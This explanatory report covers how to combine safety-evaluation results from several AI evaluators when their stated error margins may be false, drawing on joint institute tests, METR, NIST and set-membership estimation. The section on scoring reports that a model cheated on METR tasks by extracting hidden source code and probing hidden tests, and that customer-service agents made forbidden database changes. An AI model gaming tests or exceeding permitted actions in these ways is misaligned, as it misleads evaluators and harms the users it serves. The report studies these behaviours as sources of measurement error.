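# Combining safety evaluation results from several evaluators whose stated error bounds may be wrong

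## What is combined when several evaluators test the same AI model?

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, in areas where it could cause serious harm, such as hacking, fraud or weapons-making. The company that built the model usually runs such tests, and outside auditors, research groups and government institutes may run them too. "Evaluator" here means any party that measures a model and reports a result.

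When several evaluators measure the same property of an AI model, each may report a value with a margin of error. Anyone who has to act on the results, such as a company deciding whether to release the model, needs to combine these ranges into one. This is easy if every margin is right, but hard when some are too narrow and nobody knows which. Most of the rules for this situation come from clock synchronisation, statistics and metrology (the science of measurement). Applying them to AI evaluators is an inference from those fields, not an established practice.

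### What an evaluation measures

The simplest result is a success rate. The evaluator gives the model a fixed set of hazardous tasks, lets it try each one several times, and reports the share of attempts that succeed. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which government institutes gave two openly available models hacking exercises from two public collections, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). The models worked as agents, meaning they could run commands, read the output and try again over many steps. They attempted each task ten times, using up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) per attempt. In one configuration, the stronger model succeeded in 10.5% of its attempts on Cybench and 67.5% on Intercode.

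The target quantity is the number that all the evaluators set out to measure, with the model version, tasks, tools and scoring fixed. A result means little unless the evaluator states these details. Scoring alone can change the result a great deal. Seah and colleagues reported the share of successful attempts, but also discussed pass@10, which credits a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. For the weaker model, 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, and pass@10 would count all 45 as solved. An evaluator who reports the share of successful attempts and another who reports pass@10 can therefore both be right and still give very different numbers. Combining those numbers would make no sense, because the evaluators measured different quantities.

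When evaluators estimate the same quantity, its true value is the success rate that an evaluator would find with an unlimited number of attempts. Nobody can observe this value directly.

### Stated bounds, coverage and hard bounds

With a limited number of attempts, luck moves the result up or down, so evaluators attach a stated bound, the plus-or-minus margin around the reported value. For example, 40 ± 6 per cent gives the interval from 34 to 46 per cent, written [34, 46]. A stated bound is called a false bound if the true value lies outside the interval, even if the evaluator acted in good faith.

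The most common stated bound is a 95% confidence interval. Suppose that a model succeeds with probability p on each of n independent attempts. The observed share then scatters around p with a typical error, the standard error, of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For a true rate of 38% and 400 attempts, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points and the margin about 4.8 points. A margin of 2 points would take roughly 2,260 attempts, since the margin shrinks only with the square root of n. (When the task set mixes easy tasks with nearly impossible ones and each gets the same number of attempts, luck matters somewhat less than this formula implies.)

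The 95% figure is the claimed coverage, meaning the share of repeated uses in which the interval contains the true value. If an evaluator repeated the measurement a hundred times, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value and about five would miss it, even if no one made a mistake. A hard bound is a stronger claim that the margin always holds, such as a clock maker's guarantee of a maximum drift. Random attempts cannot give a useful hard bound on a success rate, because a model that succeeds 38% of the time could, with very small probability, fail 400 times in a row.

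The distinction matters as soon as there is more than one interval. If four evaluators state hard bounds and all their claims are true, the true value must lie in all four intervals, so we can safely discard any value that one of them excludes. If two of the intervals don't overlap, at least one claim is false.

Neither inference holds for four 95% intervals. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four contain the truth is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. For ten evaluators it is about 60%. If the errors may be dependent, the chance for four is still at least 80%, because four 5% chances of a miss add up to at most 20%. Adding evaluators therefore makes it more likely that at least one correctly stated interval misses the truth. Two such intervals can also fail to overlap by chance, although this happens less than 1% of the time for a given pair of equally precise intervals.

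An evaluator can get closer to a hard bound by widening the margin. For example, a margin of ±5 at 95% coverage becomes about ±8.4 at 99.9%. Treating the wider interval as a hard bound is a fair approximation if chance is the only source of error, but AI evaluations usually have other sources of error too.

Readers often cannot tell which kind of margin they are looking at. Seah and colleagues used three kinds in one document: confidence intervals, plain standard errors, and 95% credible intervals, which hold the quantity with 95% probability given a statistical model and some prior assumptions. In *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' record of a joint test by government institutes in November 2024, the British institute reported 94.8 ± 0.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without defining the ±. GSM8K's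 standard test set has 1,319 problems, for which the formula above gives a standard error of 0.6 points. The margin is therefore probably one standard error, which has about 68% coverage. Anyone who took it for a 95% interval would be using a margin half as wide as it should be.

### Who evaluates frontier models

Developers themselves do much of the testing of frontier models, the most capable AI models. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams first check whether a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability and, if it does, whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders may confirm the developer's results, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

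Only some of this work produces results that can be combined. An assessor who reruns the developer's test with identical prompts and scoring produces a second value for the same target quantity. If the assessor uses different methods, the result may measure something else under the same name, and a contractor who designs a special biology test produces a number with no other measurement to combine it with. Full reruns are uncommon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors more often repeat selected results, such as surprising ones or those close to a threshold, and the lack of technical standards makes it difficult to compare results across assessors.

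In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their new models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). They are renegotiated versions of Biden-era agreements. An executive order of 2 June then set up a voluntary framework for the government to review "covered frontier models" before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

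Embedded evaluators are a newer kind of outside evaluator. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, describes them in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) as having employee-like access to a developer's training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have often seen only the final checkpoint, the version saved shortly before public release, whereas some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is already using the model internally. Anthropic named Faculty, a business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged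 that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September.

Embedding can make results harder to combine, because an embedded team may test an intermediate checkpoint while a government institute tests the final one. The two results then estimate different quantities.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, adds auditors to the list. The law firm note *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) says the commitments are voluntary, so the accord creates no legal duty to submit to an audit. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing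 method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

Under the accord, an external auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The result may well be a verdict in words, without a rate or an error margin. The same is true of the broader audits proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which would verify a developer's safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. The paper defines four levels of assurance, and at the lower levels the auditor relies more on what the company supplies. Checking the developer's own logs may be valuable, but it does not measure the model a second time.

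Contracts may also keep some results out of public view. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Outsiders can combine only the intervals they can see, which may not be a representative sample.

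### Three joint tests by government institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, ran three exercises that are the closest example of several evaluators deliberately measuring the same quantity. All three aimed to improve methods, and the participants treated the scores as secondary. The group changed its name in late 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

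The pilot, published in November 2024, came closest to plain repetition. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, on GSM8K and on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. Their technical staff met weekly and compared settings. On SQuAD2.0 they deliberately varied the prompts to see how this affected the results. Only the American institute ran a third test, which covered fourteen languages. The American and British institutes reported error margins with their results on the two shared tests, but the Singaporean institute did not.

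A joint exercise in February 2025 divided the work further, into a multilingual part and a cybersecurity part led by the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the multilingual part, in which institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested whether two models' safeguards held up in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten. Japan and Australia independently ran the Japanese and Mandarin Chinese tests with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups, so those two languages were measured twice. Human annotators at the participating institutes then judged the responses in their own languages, and their judgements overrode the automated scorer's. The Kiswahili result thus depends on Singapore's run and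 another institute's annotators.

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, and the hacking tests described earlier were half of it. For that half, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia each ran the same baseline evaluations to make sure that their set-ups agreed, then divided up the variations in randomness settings, token limits, prompts and tools. Kenya, Canada and South Korea joined them for the analysis. In the other half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests while France and South Korea ran variations. The United States did not take part.

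Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded the role of every member institute in all three exercises and found no later exercise that had been published. Their coding yields 29 cases of an institute belonging to an exercise. Adding up their entries, the institute is recorded as running a model in only 13 of those cases, though they caution that the published reports may omit some work. Even so, the number of participating institutes is a poor guide to how many separate measurements of one quantity exist. Most of the numbers in these exercises come from one measurement, and a few come from two or three.

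### A running example

Real cases with many intervals for one target quantity are scarce, so this report compares combining rules using an example with made-up numbers. Evaluators A to D measure a model's success rate on a fixed set of hazardous tasks. The true rate is 38%, but none of them knows this. Evaluator E joins them in one variant of the example, and evaluator F in another.

| Evaluator | Reported value (%) | Interval | Contains 38? |
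|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 ± 6 | [34, 46] | yes |
| B | 36 ± 5 | [31, 41] | yes |
| C | 42 ± 6 | [36, 48] | yes |
| D | 39 ± 5 | [34, 44] | yes |
| E (conflict case only) | 47 ± 2 | [45, 49] | no |
| F (false-agreement case only) | 42 ± 2 | [40, 44] | no |

The conflict case adds E to evaluators A through D. E's interval does not overlap B's or D's, so anyone who compares the five intervals can see that something is wrong, but not which evaluator is at fault. The error is harder to notice in the false-agreement case, where F replaces E, because F's interval overlaps all the others even though it misses the true value by two points. E and F each state the smallest margin in their group. If those margins were 95% confidence intervals, each would imply more than 2,000 attempts, and a reader could easily mistake E or F for the most careful evaluator.

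A rule for combining such reports must produce a result that contains the true value and is narrow enough to use. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, since the range from 0 to 100% always contains the true value and a single number is as narrow as possible. How narrow the result must be depends on the decision. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model with a success rate above 45%. A combined range of [36, 41] shows that the safeguards aren't required, provided that it contains the true value. The range [31, 48], which keeps every value that at least one of A to D allows, contains 38 but doesn't show whether the safeguards are required, because it includes values both above and below 45%.

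## Why are the error bounds stated in AI evaluations often wrong?

Real evaluations can produce intervals that miss the true value, as those of the invented evaluators E and F do. Sometimes the formula for the margin of error doesn't suit the data. In other cases, the software around the model, the scoring rule or a faulty task shifts the result, and the usual formulas don't include these effects.

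### Too few attempts, or too few tasks

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI gave no margin of error for this success rate. The shaded band on its chart of the average number of completed steps shows the range from the worst attempt to the best. That range tends to widen with more attempts, whereas a confidence interval narrows.

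Readers who want a margin for 3 out of 10 must calculate it themselves. The standard error formula from the previous section gives √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or 14.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 58%. This method, the normal approximation, assumes that the observed share scatters around the true rate in a symmetrical bell curve, which is a poor assumption with ten attempts. The exact interval avoids this assumption by including only the true rates that are consistent with the observed count. Its lower limit, about 7%, is the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit, about 65%, is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

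The two intervals are almost equally wide, but the normal approximation sits too low. It includes a true success rate of 2%, although a model with that rate would have less than a 0.1% chance of succeeding three times in ten attempts. It also excludes 60%, although a model with that rate would have more than a 5% chance of three or fewer successes.

The approximation is even worse when success is rare, as it often is for dangerous capabilities. A model with a true success rate of 10% fails all ten attempts 35% of the time, and the formula then gives 0 ± 0, so the stated 95% interval contains the true rate only about 65% of the time. The exact interval after ten failures runs from 0 to 31%.

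So few attempts also make it hard to tell whether two results really differ. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The exact interval for this result, about 26 to 88%, overlaps most of the earlier one. If the two checkpoints had the same true success rate and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time. The improvement is probably real, though, because the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack that the earlier one had not. In a separate study of computing budgets, AISI acknowledged that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

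Evaluators can get more attempts by repeating the same tasks, but a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again, so a repeat adds less information than an attempt at a new task. If every task gets m attempts, and attempts at the same task have correlation ρ, then for a claim about tasks of this kind in general, the variance of the success rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the formula for independent attempts gives.

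Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran AI agents on the airline and retail parts of tau2-bench, a public test in which an agent serves a simulated customer and can change bookings or orders in a database. In 540 episodes without added safeguards, each covering one customer's request, the agents made a forbidden change 11.1% of the time. If the episodes were independent, the 95% interval would be about 8.5 to 13.8%. But the episodes covered only 90 tasks, so Im resampled whole tasks and got an interval of 6.1 to 16.5%, about twice as wide. For a different rate, calculated from all 2,160 episodes in the study (24 for each task), Im's interval is about three times as wide as the formula for independent episodes would give.

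### Which tasks is the margin about?

Whether the wider interval is the right one depends on which quantity is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a test, while generalised accuracy is its performance on all the possible questions from which those were sampled.

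In an extreme case, a model always solves 38 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 62, and an evaluator gives it four attempts at each. The score is 38% from 400 attempts, and the formula for independent attempts gives a margin of 4.8 points. For benchmark accuracy the correct margin is zero, because rerunning the test would produce the same score. For generalised accuracy the correct margin is about 9.5 points, twice what the formula gives, because repeated attempts at a task add no information and the evaluator has only 100 independent results.

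Real models fall between these extremes, and two tests with the same average score can need different margins. In NIST's *New Report*, an overview of AI 800-3, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Performance varied more between questions on the table problems, while the models were less consistent across repeated attempts at the same logic question. More attempts per question would therefore narrow the margin more on the logic test than on the table test. Narrowing the margin for generalised accuracy on the table problems would require more questions.

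Keller and colleagues propose a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. They tested it on results from 22 AI models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simpler methods did, but it requires extra assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine. According to NIST, two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy.

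The target in this report is benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on a fixed set of tasks. An evaluator who tests a new sample of similar tasks measures that target only indirectly, so the error bound must also account for the variation due to which tasks were sampled.

### The set-up around the model

An AI agent needs software called a harness, which passes on each task, carries out the model's chosen actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules a model must discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning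 between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher score cost $19,000 to produce, compared with $26,000 for the lower one.

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the lowest reasoning effort, "none", which is 34 points above its score with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

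Both scores may be accurate for the combination of model and harness that produced them, but neither measures the model alone, and scores from different harnesses are not comparable. TNW admits that its launch coverage wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7%.

Much smaller differences in set-up can also make results differ by more than their stated margins. In the November 2024 pilot, the institutes from Singapore, Britain and the United States all gave Llama-3.1 405B eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step through the GSM8K mathematics problems. Their results still differed by more than five points. When they shared their code and read the transcripts, they found that their software extracted the model's answers differently and cut off its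 reasoning at different lengths. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, fixing this raised Singapore's score from 89.9% to 96.2%. The other two institutes had stated margins of only 0.5 and 0.6 points.

After the repair, the results nearly agreed. Britain reported 94.8 ± 0.6% and the United States 96.4 ± 0.5%. These intervals do not overlap, but the margins are probably standard errors, in which case the 95% intervals are roughly 93.6 to 96.0% and 95.4 to 97.4%, which do overlap. Chance still may not explain the remaining gap, because these standard errors mostly reflect which questions happened to be in the test, and both institutes used the same questions. The British institute seems to have used different worked examples from the other two, which may account for some of the difference.

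The three institutes disagreed far more on SQuAD2.0, the reading test, where they deliberately used different prompts. Britain reported 73.3 ± 0.4%, Singapore 77.5% and the United States 82.7 ± 0.3%. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions. The gap between the British and American scores is about 19 times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. The institutes differed in their elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do.

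### Which settings mattered in the joint agent test?

The cybersecurity half of the July 2025 exercise is useful because the institutes mostly changed one setting at a time. They ran two models, labelled E and F (unrelated to the invented evaluators), on the Cybench and Intercode hacking tasks. Seah and colleagues then fitted one statistical model to all the runs to estimate each setting's effect.

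Of these settings, only temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, had a clear effect, and only on one of the two models. The affected model is Model E in the document's main analysis but Model F in its summary of key findings. The detailed results support the main analysis, since Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% when the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F had additional settings that kept it from choosing very unlikely words, which may have limited the effect of temperature. In the fraud and leakage half of the exercise, South Korea varied the temperature of another model from 0 to 1 and found no significant difference.

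Changing the prompt moved the average scores, but the effect was not statistically clear. Model E's Intercode score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one alternative prompt and 62.8% with another. Model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. Seah and colleagues warn that their intervals remained wide even with ten attempts per task, so the result doesn't show that changing the prompt has no effect. A five-point drop is as large as the margins that evaluators B and D state in the running example.

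Taking away a tool had no clear effect either, but this was a mild test. The institutes removed the model's direct access to either Python or the command line but left both programs installed. The agents soon found they could reach one through the other, though this used more tokens. On Intercode, removing the Python tool multiplied Model E's token use by 13 and Model F's by 120. With a tighter token limit, the same change might have lowered the scores considerably.

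Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes, even though Model E had reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. The transcripts suggest that Model E mostly used the extra tokens to repeat itself, since in 55% of its attempts it gave nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next.

Newer models make better use of a large token budget. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, success rates rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget AISI gave it. A score therefore depends on the budget used, and AISI concluded from later tests in several fields that modest limits can miss substantial gains.

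The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. The Decoder, a news site, reports that in AISI's data, the length of task that leading models can manage doubled every 40 to 50 days with a budget of 50 million tokens and every 67 to 91 days with a lower one. If all evaluators set their budgets too low, their results may agree and still understate what the model can do.

### How to score an attempt

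Evaluators can also disagree about the same attempt. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, faced this problem when estimating the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness, and calculated the horizon in three ways.

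| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none stated |

The interval for counting cheating as failure overlaps the interval for discarding it between 13 and 40 hours, but this range is not a combined estimate, because the two intervals describe different quantities. The estimate of 11.3 hours is for tasks that Sol completes by permitted means, with every attempt to cheat counted as a failure. The estimate of 71 hours uses only the attempts in which METR detected no cheating. Those attempts are not a fair sample, because discarding the rest left no data for several informative long tasks. Both estimates also come from the same runs, so the overlap is not independent confirmation.

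METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR also suspects that the prompts in its harness and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. A second evaluator using the same tasks with a different harness might therefore see less cheating, which would make the choice of scoring rule matter less.

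Im examined a more ordinary scoring problem on the full set of 2,160 customer-service episodes. The study applied four automatic scoring methods to the same episodes:

- tau2-bench's own scoring, which compares the agent's actions and the final state of the database with an answer key
- a judge, meaning a second language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the agent passed
- the same judge with the company's policy document added to its instructions
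- a simple rule that checks only whether a database change occurred when the task called for one

The benchmark's own scoring passed about 53% of the episodes, the simple rule about 77%, and the judge without the policy document about 96%. These figures follow from the counts and overlaps that Im reports. Sampling error cannot explain the differences, because every method scored the same conversations.

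Running the judge repeatedly would not have revealed the problem. When Im ran the judge twice on each episode, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. An evaluator who based the margin of error on the variation between repeated verdicts would state a very small margin around a result that may be far off.

To find out which methods were more accurate, two people labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any automatic verdict. Their final labels, weighted to represent the full set, imply that the agents handled about 57% of the requests correctly. The benchmark's own scoring gave a similar rate, but it disagreed with the human label on about 18% of the episodes. It wrongly passed 7% and wrongly failed 11%, so its errors largely cancelled out in the average. The judge wrongly passed about 40% and wrongly failed only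 2%, so its errors did not cancel out.

Using a stronger judge and giving it the policy document changed the direction of the error. In 11 of the 120 episodes, people confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden database change. The original judge passed all 11, with or without the document. GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger judge, passed 6 of them without the document. With the document, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that people had found correct in every respect. Two evaluators could therefore use the same judge model on the same transcripts and report very different rates if only one gave it the document.

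The human labels also have weaknesses. One annotator was the study's author, Im, and the other was a colleague from the same organisation. In the first round, they agreed about 84% of the time on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, but only 65% of the time on whether it had followed the policy. The evidence against the original judge is still strong, because its errors were large and almost all in one direction. The evidence about which method is best at detecting policy breaches is much weaker, and Im does not claim to rank the methods on this.

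Seah and colleagues found similar disagreement in the fraud and leakage tests, which human annotators and two judge models scored in nine languages. Depending on the language, one judge model's scores differed from the annotators' on 15 to 36% of the tasks and the other's on 23 to 41%. Both judge models tended to be too lenient. For example, they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin Chinese, however, both were stricter than the annotators, so no single correction would work for every language.

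### Faulty tasks

A task may be broken even when the set-up is sensible and the scoring rule is fair. The instructions for one Intercode exercise in the joint test referred to a file as "encrypt.txt", but its real name was "encrypt.py". According to Seah and colleagues, this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another exercise, both models failed all ten attempts. The agent couldn't download a file from inside the test environment, although the researchers could open it in an ordinary web browser.

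Four such failures among the 790 Intercode attempts in a run lower the score by only half a point, but the problem may have been much more widespread. Seah and colleagues searched the transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout" and found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

If all of those attempts would otherwise have succeeded, the faults lowered Model F's Intercode score by about 17 points and Model E's by about 4. Without the faults, Model F would then have scored slightly higher than Model E, instead of 56.5% to Model E's 67.5%. The true effect must be smaller, since the agents could still have solved the tasks in other ways and a keyword search makes mistakes. Still, the faults may have distorted the comparison between the models as well as their scores.

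Faulty tasks usually lower the scores of strong models more. If a share q of the tasks is impossible to pass, and the faults affect easy and hard tasks equally, a model that succeeds at rate p on sound tasks will score (1 − q)p. With 10% of the tasks broken, a model with a true rate of 38% scores about 34%, and one with a true rate of 90% scores 81%. Running more attempts only measures the lowered score more precisely.

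Some faults raise the score. Sol found hidden source code that made a task easier than its designers intended, and a model that exploits such a flaw can appear more capable than it is.

Evaluators can look for broken tasks by reading transcripts. Keller and colleagues' statistical model may also help, because an unusually high difficulty estimate can be a sign that a question is flawed. Seah and colleagues suggest considering whether to leave out tasks that agents repeatedly fail because of the environment. Leaving tasks out changes the target quantity, so results remain comparable only if every evaluator leaves out the same ones.

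### What a stated bound normally includes

A standard 95% interval for a success rate accounts for random variation from the limited number of attempts. It may also account for random variation in which tasks are in the test, depending on the evaluator's method. It normally leaves out the effects of the harness, prompt, token budget, scoring rule and faulty tasks.

These omissions matter most when the stated margin is small. Suppose that several evaluators measure the same success rate, and that small differences in their set-ups scatter the results with a standard deviation of 3 points. This is a modest assumption, since the three SQuAD2.0 scores in the pilot had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, although those institutes varied their prompts on purpose. If the true rate is 38% and each evaluator makes 400 attempts, the stated 95% interval of ± 4.8 points contains the true rate only about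 78% of the time. With 2,260 attempts, the stated margin shrinks to ± 2 points, and the interval contains the true rate only about 47% of the time.

The larger test is still better because its result is closer to the truth on average, but its stated margin is much less trustworthy. Evaluators E and F could each have counted every attempt correctly and still reported a false bound. Physics and chemistry laboratories have long dealt with results that vary more than their stated uncertainties imply.

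An evaluator can include some of the missing error by repeating the test with several reasonable prompts, harnesses and scoring methods and reporting how much the results vary. The institutes in the pilot found this gave them a fuller picture of the model. The result then describes a range of set-ups, so it can be combined only with results for a similar range. There is no settled standard for doing this yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026, says that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge".

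## When does intersecting the intervals work, and how does one false bound break it?

The simplest way to combine several intervals is to take their intersection, which is the set of values that lie in all of them. Its lower end is the largest lower end that any evaluator reported, and its upper end is the smallest upper end. If the largest lower end exceeds the smallest upper end, the intersection is empty.

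In the running example, evaluators A to D report the intervals [34, 46], [31, 41], [36, 48] and [34, 44], whose intersection is [36, 41]. It contains the true rate of 38% and is half as wide as the narrowest of the four intervals. C sets the lower end and B sets the upper end, so A and D could have reported slightly different values without changing the result.

### What the rule guarantees when every bound is true

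Evaluator i states an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] for the true value θ. If all the evaluators state hard bounds and all the bounds are true, then θ ≥ lᵢ for every i, so θ is at least the largest lᵢ. Likewise, θ is at most the smallest uᵢ. The intersection therefore contains θ.

No smaller set is guaranteed to contain the true rate. Suppose the true rate were 40%, which is in the intersection. A's report would be exact, B's would be 4 points too low, C's 2 points too high and D's 1 point too low. These errors are all within the stated margins, so the evaluators could have produced the same four reports, and a rule that excluded 40% would miss the true rate in that case. The same argument applies to every other value in the intersection, so narrowing it further requires information that the reports don't contain.

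The order of the reports makes no difference. *An interval-valued recursive estimation framework for linearly parameterized systems* (2022) applies the rule one interval at a time, keeping the larger lower end and the smaller upper end of the new interval and the current result. The result can only stay the same or shrink, so an evaluator who states a uselessly wide margin does no harm.

The rule comes from set-membership (or bounded-error) estimation, which Fred Schweppe and Hans Witsenhausen introduced in the late 1960s and control engineers have developed since. The engineer assumes only that errors stay within known limits, not that they follow a probability distribution, and keeps every value consistent with all the measurements. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to machines whose behaviour depends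 on unknown parameters. The method discards a parameter value only if some observed movement would have required a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, larger than the assumed limit. The true value is guaranteed to be among those kept as long as no error exceeds its limit, even if the errors are correlated or all lie in the same direction.

*Distributed interpolatory algorithms for set membership estimation* (2018) covers the setting closest to a group of AI evaluators, in which several computers each measure the same unknown quantity with bounded noise. Each computer keeps the set of values consistent with its own measurements. The computers then exchange estimates with their neighbours until the estimates converge to a point consistent with all the measurements.

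### How quickly the intersection narrows

Suppose that n evaluators all state a margin of ±r, and that their errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −r and r. The width of the intersection is then 2r minus the difference between the highest and lowest reported values. That difference averages 2r(n − 1)/(n + 1), so the average width is 4r/(n + 1). With four evaluators and margins of ±6, the average width is 4.8 points, close to the 5 points that A to D give. Nine evaluators would halve it to 2.4 points, whereas halving the typical error of the mean of the reported values would take sixteen.

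Li and colleagues found a similar advantage in their more complicated setting. When the assumed limit on the disturbances is tight and the disturbances follow one of several common distributions, the width of the set shrinks roughly as 1/T, where T is the number of observations. The error bound for least squares, the standard statistical method, shrinks more slowly, as 1/√T.

*Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (Calafiore, 2026) simulates locating an object from its measured distances to several reference points. In two dimensions, each measurement confines the object to a ring around one reference point, and the object must lie where all the rings overlap. The simulation drew each error uniformly between -2% and 2% of the distance, so every bound was true. The average half-width of a box guaranteed to contain the object fell from 43 units with three reference points to 7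 with ten.

The intersection narrows this quickly only if errors sometimes come close to their stated limits. If evaluators state ±6 but never err by more than 3 points, their reported values can differ by at most 6 points, so the intersection will always be at least 6 points wide. Overly cautious margins make the intersection less useful, but it still contains the true value.

Engineers can often justify a hard bound. Calafiore mentions physical limits of a sensor and certified accuracies, such as ±3 cm for a laser range finder. He also mentions cutting off a normal distribution at three standard deviations, which treats a margin that fails about 0.3% of the time as if it never failed. AI evaluators who report success rates can only set bounds using something like this cutoff.

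### Intersecting confidence intervals

The stated bounds in AI evaluations are more often 95% confidence intervals. The intersection misses the true value whenever at least one interval does. If each of K intervals misses with probability at most α, the intersection misses with probability at most Kα, so its coverage is at least 1 − Kα (the Bonferroni inequality). For five 95% intervals, the coverage is at least 75%. If the misses are independent, it is exactly 0.95⁵, or about 77.4%.

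The coverage drops to the floor of 75% only if no two evaluators ever miss at the same time. If all five always miss together, perhaps because they score the same transcripts in the same way, the coverage is 95%. That is the maximum when each interval has exactly 95% coverage, because the intersection lies inside every interval. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, give the range for two intervals as 1 − 2α to 1 − α, or 90% to 95% here. They also note that the floor is uninformative when there are many intervals. With twenty 95% intervals the floor is zero, although if the intervals were independent, all twenty would still contain the truth about 36% of the time.

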